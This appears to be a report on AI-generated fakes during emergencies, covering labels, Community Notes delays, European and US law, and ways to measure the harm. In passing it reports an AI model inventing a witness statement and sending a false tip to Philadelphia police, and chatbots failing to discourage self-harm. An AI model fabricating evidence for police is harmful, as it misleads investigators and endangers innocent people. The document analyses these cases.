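For *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people to judge news posts with pictures. Labeling AI images made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with them. But it also made people less likely to believe true claims illustrated with labeled AI images, and more likely to believe false claims illustrated with real photographs. The effect on real photographs is a particular problem in disasters, when people often share an old picture of a different flood, which may look as if somebody has checked it because it has no label.

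Labels also don't remove all of a fake's influence. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a deepfake of a fictional official confessing to a bribe, then asked them to rate his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty).

| What viewers saw in the second experiment | Average guilt rating |
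|---|---|
| A video with the confession drowned out by noise | −0.29 |
| The deepfake, with a specific warning that it was fake | 0.62 |
| The deepfake, with no warning | 2.14 |
| A genuine video of the same confession, with a false warning that it was fake | 1.29 |
| The genuine video, with no warning | 2.18 |

The warning removed about three-fifths of the deepfake's effect. Even people who said they believed the warning were influenced by the confession. Some may have treated the video as part of the story they were given, so the effect could be smaller in a real case. But *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, which reports two further experiments, also found that a warning only partly reduced the effect of a fake accusation. So a label on a fake confession might not be enough to protect a suspect's trial. The last two rows also show that a mistaken label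 can weaken genuine evidence.

Sharing is harder to change than belief. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) reviews earlier research and reports that labels saying a post was made with AI had little effect on whether people intended to engage with it, while warnings that it might mislead were better at discouraging sharing. A label saying "This bridge has not collapsed" would therefore probably work better than one saying "made with AI." But it would take longer to add, because someone has to check the bridge first, whereas software can add the AI label within seconds.

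### Removing the money and the accounts

On March 3, 2026, X announced that users who post AI-generated videos of armed conflict without disclosing it will lose their share of advertising income for 90 days, and permanently if they do it again. Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* calls this the platform's first AI disclosure requirement. 404 Media's *X will stop paying people for sharing unlabeled AI-generated war footage* (2026) notes that users can still share the videos.

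The penalty makes sense for people who post fakes for money, but it doesn't cover a fake wildfire, an altered picture of a suspect, or anything posted by someone outside the payment program. X also has to detect the violation, and it labeled a smaller share of the September test uploads than any other platform tested. Extending the rule to disasters and manhunts would be a simple improvement.

Platforms also remove networks of accounts that deceive people about who runs them. Meta's rules, for example, ban coordinated campaigns that depend on fake accounts. Removal totals are poor evidence of how well such rules work in an emergency. Wu and colleagues report that a Chinese enforcement campaign in 2026 removed more than 5.6 million items and penalized about 49,000 accounts, but these figures cover every kind of illegal information. Investigating a network also takes time, and ordinary people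 do most of the sharing.

### Slowing a post and linking to official information

A platform can leave a post up but stop recommending it. For several years, TikTok's community guidelines have excluded unverified claims about unfolding emergencies from its main recommended feed. Platforms can take this step before anyone has established whether a claim is true, and they can reverse it more easily than a deletion.

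Rijsbosch and colleagues found that 9.31 percent of the moderation decisions Instagram reported to an EU database between January 2025 and September 2026 concerned synthetic media. Instagram removed or demoted nearly all of those posts. The database doesn't show how many fakes Instagram missed or how many of the posts concerned emergencies.

The main risk is that a platform will hide the few posts that matter most, such as the one from the shop worker who saw people running past the north entrance of the shopping center. That post was also an unverified claim about an unfolding emergency. Platforms could reduce this risk by slowing reposts of a claim while still showing original posts to people nearby, including monitoring staff.

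Google and YouTube also show panels with official or reference information during some major events. If software chooses the wrong panel, the panel can start a rumor. When Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris caught fire in April 2019, YouTube placed an encyclopedia entry about the September 11 attacks under live video of the fire. A panel that links to the responsible agency's page is safer, if the agency publishes the page early and keeps it current.

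### Community Notes arrive after most of the sharing

Community Notes can work well when they appear. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which reposts fell by 46 percent. But *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that X displays only 9 percent of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post. Meta, which has adopted a similar system, publishes 6 percent.

Part of the delay comes from X's formula, which in effect starts every note with about nine ratings of zero. A note needs an adjusted score of at least 0.40, so the average from its real raters must be at least

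0.40 × (1 + 8.97 ÷ number of ratings).

The average adjusts for each rater's viewpoint and usual generosity. A note with ten ratings needs an average of about 0.76, while one with 50 needs 0.47. This makes it harder for a few friends to push a bad note through, but it also holds back good notes that few people have seen. Laprevotte found that, among 529,847 undisplayed notes that had passed X's other main tests, about a third had a high enough average but too few ratings.

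The delay matters because many crisis rumors are over within hours.

| What happened | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Nearly all the posts affirming the Sydney mosque-raid rumor appeared | 80 minutes |
| Corrections caught up with false posts after the "scanner" claim about Sunil Tripathi | 2 hours 38 minutes |
| 90 percent of the posts about the girl in the Boston Marathon appeared | about 15½ hours |
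| A helpful note appeared on a misleading X post (median, 2024–2025) | 15.6 hours |
| A note appeared on a false post about Hurricanes Helene or Milton (median, among those that got one) | 46 hours |

The last two figures come from *The trust-consensus paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025). The comparison somewhat favors Community Notes, because it measures their delay from each post rather than from the start of the rumor. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) cites a finding that only 13.5 percent of helpful notes are in place by a post's half-life, which usually means the time the post takes to get half its views.

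Most false posts in a crisis never get a note. De la Fuente and colleagues examined 50 widely seen posts with false or harmful claims about the two hurricanes, and only 10 percent had a visible note. The figure was just over 20 percent for 50 false posts about who had tried to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. Some notes also disappear. An influencer who claimed that Hurricane Milton was manufactured asked followers to vote down the note on the claim, and the note disappeared within about an hour. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2 percent of displayed notes later disappeared, although some of the removals may have been justified.

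X's Community Notes can fall short even when it has enough volunteers. Indicator's *How the Crabtree conspiracy played out on X's Community Notes* counted 358 notes about the man who disarmed a gunman in the Bondi Beach attack, all proposed within three days. A television network had correctly identified the man within about four hours.

AI has increased the supply of Community Notes on X but has done little to shorten the wait for a verdict on them. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes for the company that runs X, report that the number of notes displayed each day has risen by 86 percent since AI systems began writing them. But people still have to rate the notes, and the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that AI-written notes took a median of 6.0 hours to reach a verdict, compared with 6.3 for human-written ones. Writing notes faster can also spread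 errors. The Columbia Journalism Review describes an incorrect AI-written note about a "No Kings" protest that people shared as a screenshot before raters had finished judging it.

Ordinary replies can correct a misleading post much faster than Community Notes. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) found that the first fact-checking reply typically appeared within about six minutes, while the first note wasn't even written until 9.7 hours after the post. Replies can be wrong, and many readers never open them, but a platform could move a reply to the top if it came from the emergency agency responsible for the area.

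### What European and British law requires

The transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act have applied since August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). Developers must put machine-readable marks on AI output, and people or organizations that use AI to make a deepfake must disclose that they did. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) says that systems already on the market had until December 2 to add the marks, and that fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

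The disclosure duty doesn't apply to people acting in a purely personal capacity. So it wouldn't cover most teenagers who send their parents a picture of an intruder, and it probably wouldn't have covered the office worker in Daejeon if he had lived in Europe. It also exempts uses that the law authorizes for investigating crime, which might include an AI portrait published by police.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce serious risks to the public, and lists prominent labels on realistic fakes as one way to do so. Under Article 36, the Commission can require these platforms to assess their role in a crisis and reduce it, for up to three months at first, but the platforms choose the specific measures. The Act defines a crisis as extraordinary circumstances that seriously threaten public security or health in the EU or a significant part of it.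 A pandemic or a war could qualify, but a local manhunt almost certainly wouldn't. Article 48 provides for voluntary crisis protocols, in which platforms might agree to display official information prominently.

The UK's Online Safety Act requires platforms to remove illegal content swiftly once they know about it. It also created an offense of sending a message that the sender knows is false, intending to cause non-trivial harm to people likely to see it. A platform that receives a complaint about a post naming a false suspect has to judge what the sender knew and intended, which is hard to do in a few minutes. During a threat to public safety, the government can direct the regulator, Ofcom, to make platforms publish what they are doing about the threat, but this doesn't require them to remove anything.

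In August 2024, a court sentenced a prankster to three months in jail for the offense after he pretended in a TikTok livestream that rioters were chasing him through Derby. Police also arrested a woman who had posted the false name for the Southport killer, but they later dropped the case for lack of evidence.

### Who the hoax offenses reach

In England and Wales, wasting police time can lead to up to six months in prison. The offense covers knowingly making a false report to anyone, not just the police, if the report raises fears for someone's safety and wastes police time. It could therefore apply to a teenager who fools a parent into calling 999.

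US federal law punishes hoaxes about certain serious crimes, such as bombings and terrorist attacks, with up to five years in prison, or longer if someone is hurt or killed. Courts can also make the offender repay the cost of the emergency response. A hoax about a wolf or flood would generally fall outside this law, though state laws on false emergency reports cover many other cases. Another federal law, Section 230, protects platforms from most liability for what their users post. The Take It Down Act, which regulators began enforcing in May 2026, requires fast removal, but it covers only intimate images and gives platforms 48 hours.

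| Law | Sincere sharer | Prankster | Platform | AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | No | Usually not, if acting privately | Only for AI tools it provides | Yes |
| EU Digital Services Act | No | Not directly | Yes | Only if it runs a covered service |
| UK Online Safety Act | No | If they knew it was false and meant harm | Yes | Some chatbots |
| Wasting police time (England and Wales) | No | Yes | Generally not | Generally not |
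| US federal hoax law | No | For certain serious crimes | Generally not | Generally not |
| Obstruction by deception (South Korea) | No | Yes, as alleged in Daejeon | Generally not | Generally not |

None of these laws punishes people who share false material they believe is true, and punishing them would be unfair. But these people spread much of the false material, so prosecuting hoaxers can't replace clear appeals, quick corrections and better platform design. The offenses also apply poorly to the Philadelphia tip, because they depend on what a person knew, and nobody at Anthropic knew that the model was inventing a witness statement.

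### The case against fast removal

Removing posts quickly would stop some rumors sooner, but it would also remove satire, genuine footage and true statements that officials wrongly deny. Removing true statements is the most serious of these errors. In January 2020, police in Wuhan, China, reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang, accusing him of spreading false information, after he warned colleagues about what turned out to be COVID-19. In Daejeon, the city government itself distributed the fake wolf picture, and a resident who correctly posted that there was no wolf at that intersection would have contradicted an official emergency text.

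Genuine footage is also easy to lose. In 2017, YouTube's automatic systems removed thousands of videos documenting the war in Syria, including some that human rights investigators wanted as evidence. A platform could similarly remove a witness's only copy of a video of a shooting before detectives find it.

Satire is easier to protect when it is obvious. The AI Act requires only an unobtrusive disclosure for evidently satirical work. But a joke can lose its context when somebody forwards it, as happened with the Spokane police's own picture of an officer and a dachshund.

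These are good reasons not to let agencies order the removal of anything they call false, but much weaker objections to measures that platforms can undo. A platform could ask users to confirm before they repost an unverified claim, stop recommending it for a few hours, and attach the agency's statement and any evidence that contradicts it. It could limit immediate removal to material that is confirmed to be fake and puts someone in danger, such as a forged evacuation order or an altered picture with an innocent man's name. The platform should keep a copy for investigators, tell the person who posted it why it was removed, and have a human review any appeal the same day.

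## Measuring afterwards what the false material cost

Platforms, lawmakers and emergency agencies could choose among these measures more easily if they knew how much harm synthetic media does. After an event, reviewers can estimate how much AI added to the cost of false reports. That will be less than the total cost, because people would have sent some false reports without AI.

### What would have happened without AI

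The right baseline for measuring AI's effect is the same event with only ordinary rumors, old photographs, manual editing and human hoaxers. A baseline with no false reports would greatly overstate AI's effect, because rumors alone can disrupt a response. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, rumors of looting and lawlessness halted or delayed many recovery efforts, according to Inside Climate News' *AI Can Help Limit the Spread of Misinformation During Natural Disaster* (2025).

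For each false lead, reviewers can ask whether a falsehood made without AI would have had the same effect. People first used ordinary photographs to accuse the retired banker in Toronto, so AI probably wasn't necessary there. AI mattered more in the wolf search in Daejeon, because an old photograph would not have shown the wolf at that intersection.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* applied a similar test to the 2024 elections, estimating what it would have cost to make similar content without AI. In an emergency, time matters as well as cost. A fake that takes an afternoon to make by hand might be useful in an election campaign but would come too late to affect a two-hour search.

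Suppose, with invented numbers, that false leads took up 150 staff hours during a flood, and synthetic pictures or voices prompted 50 of those hours. If reviewers judge that staff would have lost 20 of the 50 hours anyway, because the callers had also heard the story from neighbors, then AI added about 30 hours. Reviewers should also report the possible range, from zero hours if ordinary rumors would have replaced every fake to 50 if they would have replaced none. If pictures of unknown origin took up another 25 hours, AI could have added as many as 75.

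Call records can help check these judgments. Suppose a fake picture shows water pouring into a school, and calls from that district rise from 20 to 50 an hour. In a similar district where few people saw the picture, calls rise from 20 to 35 as the real flood spreads. The picture then seems to account for about 15 extra calls an hour, rather than the full increase of 30. This comparison assumes that the flood worsened equally in both places. It measures the effect of the picture, not of AI, since an old photograph of the school under water might have prompted just as many calls.

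Comparing one disaster with an earlier one is less reliable, because rumors can behave very differently even within a single event, as they did after the Boston Marathon bombing.

### What to record

Staff have to record most of this information during the event, because few will remember a week later what prompted a particular call.

| Measure | Where to find it | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Staff hours | Call, tip and case logs | Counting whole shifts instead of time spent on false leads |
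| Crews diverted | Dispatch records | Including crews that had to go there anyway |
| Minutes of delay | Arrival times at genuine emergencies | Reporting only the average, which can hide one very long wait |
| Genuine tips missed | A random sample of rejected and low-ranked tips | Counting only misses that led to a complaint |
| People wrongly accused | Reports of threats, police visits and false posts | Counting posts instead of people |

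Reviewers shouldn't combine these measures into a single score, because a ten-minute delay in reaching someone whose heart has stopped can be fatal, while ten hours spent reading useless tips is a nuisance.

Each report needs one tag for what prompted it and another for whether AI was involved. The first tag might be "saw it in person," "saw a picture or video," "heard a voice," "heard it from someone else" or "unknown." The second should allow for uncertainty. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 112 fact checks that Full Fact published between January 2025 and March 2026 about content that AI had or might have produced. The fact-checkers were certain of AI's involvement in only 33 cases and almost certain in another 13. A dispatcher has much less time to investigate, so a yes-or-no tag would often record a guess.

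Staff should also save and number each suspicious file, so that reviewers can tell whether forty calls came from forty pictures or one. They should tag genuine reports that they doubted because they suspected AI. Otherwise reviewers will miss one of the worst harms, a rescue that started late because a real video looked fake.

Near misses belong in the log too. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) points to aviation's well-established system for reporting them confidentially. The false tip that an AI model sent to Philadelphia police would count as a near miss, since a spam filter stopped it.

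To turn these records into a rate, reviewers need to know how many opportunities for harm there were. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) suggests a template: "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" Here S is the subject, O the opportunity for harm, R the harmful event and T the period. A dispatch center might ask, "Among calls from people who had seen only a picture, how many sent a crew to a false scene per month?"

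Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the number of conversations in which American chatbot users sought support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. The chatbot encouraged these problems, or failed to discourage them, in about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and about 4 million in 2025, so the share that went badly fell from 60 percent to 33 percent even though the number rose. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures to other companies' chatbots. Similarly, a dispatch center could record more false scenes simply because more people were sending it pictures.

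Finding no cases doesn't prove there were none. If staff check 300 randomly chosen dispatches and find that synthetic media prompted none of them, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 percent.

### Why incident databases can't give rates

The best-known public collections of such cases are the OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor uses a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models select events in which AI caused harm (incidents) or plausibly could (hazards). Another model writes a title and summary from three of the articles. The OECD does not independently verify the information and acknowledges that the monitor probably covers only some incidents worldwide.

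The AI Incident Database relies more on people. Contributors submit news articles and other material, and editors decide what to include. By the time Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the database had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Its contents therefore depend heavily on what those people happen to read.

At that point, the AI Incident Database listed 1,460 incidents, while the OECD monitor listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The gap is partly because the OECD's software adds articles to an event for only four days, so later coverage can appear as a separate event. Mengesha and colleagues searched part of the monitor for US cases involving chatbots and self-harm and found eight entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

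The entries also give little information about how much disruption the false material caused. According to the machine-written summary of OECD's *AI-Generated Images Spread Misinformation in Kirk Murder Investigation*, altered pictures of Charlie Kirk's killer complicated the investigation, but the summary gives no number of hours or false leads. The entry lists seven Italian-language articles, three of which have the same headline and are probably the same news agency story. The OECD's software classified one of the seven as describing no actual harm, but the event still counts as an incident because the software uses the most common classification among the articles.

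The human-edited entry on Hurricane Helene, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 817*, is more careful but no more useful for measuring the harm. It draws on eight press reports and lists emergency responders among those harmed. It describes fake pictures as having "reportedly" hindered the response, but does not give the number of crews they diverted or for how long.

Press coverage also determines which cases get into the databases. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the media favor surprising or controversial cases, and that the AI Incident Database takes almost all its media reports from English-language outlets. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies and organizations. A surprising fake, such as a picture of a wolf, is therefore more likely to be recorded than a routine one, such as a report of a blocked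 road, even if the routine one wastes more time.

Changes in coverage can look like changes in harm. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) explains that growing public interest in AI leads people to report more incidents, while individual incidents may get less coverage as AI becomes routine. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, the OECD's paper on its own monitor's data, therefore analyzes shares of media coverage.

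Databases built from news reports mostly leave out failed and unnoticed attempts. If ten hoaxes make the news, a database can't show whether hoaxers tried 20 times or 20,000. The most successful hoaxes may also be missing, because nobody realized they were hoaxes.

Mengesha and colleagues suggest that incident databases probably still provide a reasonable minimum for most kinds of harm, despite some overcounting. That seems right for the number of events after removing duplicates. The databases don't provide a minimum for the time responders lost, because many entries never establish that they lost any.

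### The case that AI changes little

Some researchers think that demand for false stories, rather than their supply, limits the damage. They argue that people have limited time and attention, and that anyone who wants to believe a false story can already find one. If fakes became easier to make, most of the additional ones would then go unseen.

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, published in July 2025, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argue that AI did not have the large effects on the 2024 elections that people had predicted. They cite an experiment that showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect. They also cite an analysis of studies from 40 countries that found people are generally good at spotting false news and tend to be too skeptical of true news. The Knight First Amendment Institute found that half of the AI uses it examined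 weren't deceptive, and that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues offer evidence closer to emergencies. Using questions about accuracy, belief and people's ability to act, they judged that 66 of the 112 items had little or no potential to cause specific harm. In 24 of those cases, this was because too few people believed the claim. Many viewers believed the fake video of Hurricane Melissa, but most of them lived outside the storm's path. AI-generated images of a real knife attack on a train in England gave a broadly accurate impression of what had happened. More than half of the items with at least a million views also had little or no such potential.

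Confirmed or suspected AI content made up 24 percent of Full Fact's checks in this period, up from 8 percent a year earlier. The total amount of false material may not have grown, because AI pictures could have replaced old photographs and manual edits. The study also can't establish how much harm AI added, because Full Fact chooses which claims to check and the harm ratings are judgments about what could happen.

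Evidence from elections is less useful for emergencies, because voters have months to decide and often have strong loyalties. Simon and Altay acknowledge that people can change their beliefs quickly when they trust the source, as they did when journalists reported the death of Queen Elizabeth II. Residents of Daejeon similarly had a source they were likely to trust when they received an official text about an escaped wolf.

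Demand also limits only the false material that people choose to look at. A call-taker has to answer every call, and someone has to read or filter every tip, so more false material can do harm on a tip line even if the public never sees it.

It would be hard to maintain that AI changes little if good records showed that false leads per 1,000 calls had risen well above the level in several comparable events before generative AI, and reviewers found that ordinary fakes could not have caused most of the increase.

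### The case that emergencies are different

The best counterargument is that a fake doesn't have to persuade many people, or anyone for long. It may be enough for one dispatcher to believe it for ten minutes. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues note that some harms require tens of thousands of people to act on a false claim and others require only one. Wu and colleagues argue that a fake disaster picture causes disruption when people act before checking it. A small rise in calls can also do harm at a center that is already busy.

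In *Riot Starter*, Sam Stockwell (2026) of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, argues that reliable information is lacking early in a crisis, and that people can use AI to fill this gap with fabricated evidence, which chatbots may then repeat as fact. A report by the institute counted at least 15 major crises between July 2024 and December 2025 in which AI-related information threats played a significant role, according to Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises*. In *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*, Horton (2026) writes that the report also warned that the UK government's crisis plans can't cope with the speed and scale of these threats.

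The count is good evidence that AI material now often accompanies crises, but it doesn't measure how much harm the material did. People use AI so widely that some synthetic media would probably appear in almost any large crisis, including one where it made no difference.

Stockwell also reports that after a driver hit a crowd in Liverpool in May 2025, inauthentic accounts produced 40 percent of the speculation that the suspect was an immigrant or asylum seeker. But inauthentic accounts don't necessarily use AI, and most of the speculation came from elsewhere. The search in Daejeon is stronger evidence, because the authorities moved crews in response to an AI-generated picture.

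This view would look much weaker if agencies kept good logs through several large emergencies and found that widely shared fakes had diverted few crews and caused no measurable delay. It would also look weaker if reviewers found that ordinary rumors would have caused nearly all the same false leads.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because one mostly studies what the public believes and the other is concerned with what responders do. AI could cause serious trouble for a dispatch center without changing most people's beliefs. The evidence for this comes from individual cases, which don't show how often it happens.

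### What AI might save

AI can also reduce the cost of false reports, and reviewers should count those savings. *Artificial Intelligence Tools in Misinformation Management during Natural Disasters* (Komendantova and Erokhin, 2025) examined how AI could help agencies find and limit false claims. Inside Climate News reported in July 2025 that the paper combined case studies with a narrative literature review, which discusses selected earlier work without pooling its results statistically.

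They considered three kinds of tool:

- language software that scans large numbers of posts and assesses their tone;
- machine learning systems that learn from earlier falsehoods and flag similar ones;
- monitoring systems that watch websites and social media for chosen words and alert the authorities.

In one example, they found that software trained on posts from Hurricane Harvey, which hit Texas in 2017, could help identify false reports about mandatory evacuations and places in shelters. They concluded that such tools could free up responders' time and help them set priorities.

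That is plausible, but a review like this can't show how many hours an agency would save. Komendantova told Inside Climate News that software needs retraining as people change their language, pictures and methods. The study also didn't focus on AI-generated falsehoods. Tone seems a particularly weak clue, because a sudden rise in negative posts could follow either a false rumor or a real levee break.

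Stockwell gives the example of SMART, an analysis tool that showed how quickly false claims spread after the Southport murders in 2024 and where in the UK they were concentrated. Stockwell also cites an experiment in which 2,000 people who believed a conspiracy theory talked with a chatbot called DebunkBot. The conversations reduced their confidence in the theory by 20 percent, and some of the reductions lasted up to two months. The political scientist Joseph Uscinski told Inside Climate News that persuasion may be harder during a disaster, when people are anxious and may not have time to use a chatbot, though he thought it was worth trying.

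An agency could test a monitoring tool by using it on randomly chosen shifts during a long flood or wildfire season. Reviewers would compare how quickly staff found dangerous false claims, and how many genuine calls for help they missed, with and without the tool. If synthetic media added 30 hours of staff work during a flood and the tool saved 40, AI would have saved 10 hours overall. But if the tool also made staff miss one family's call for rescue, the hours saved wouldn't make up for it.
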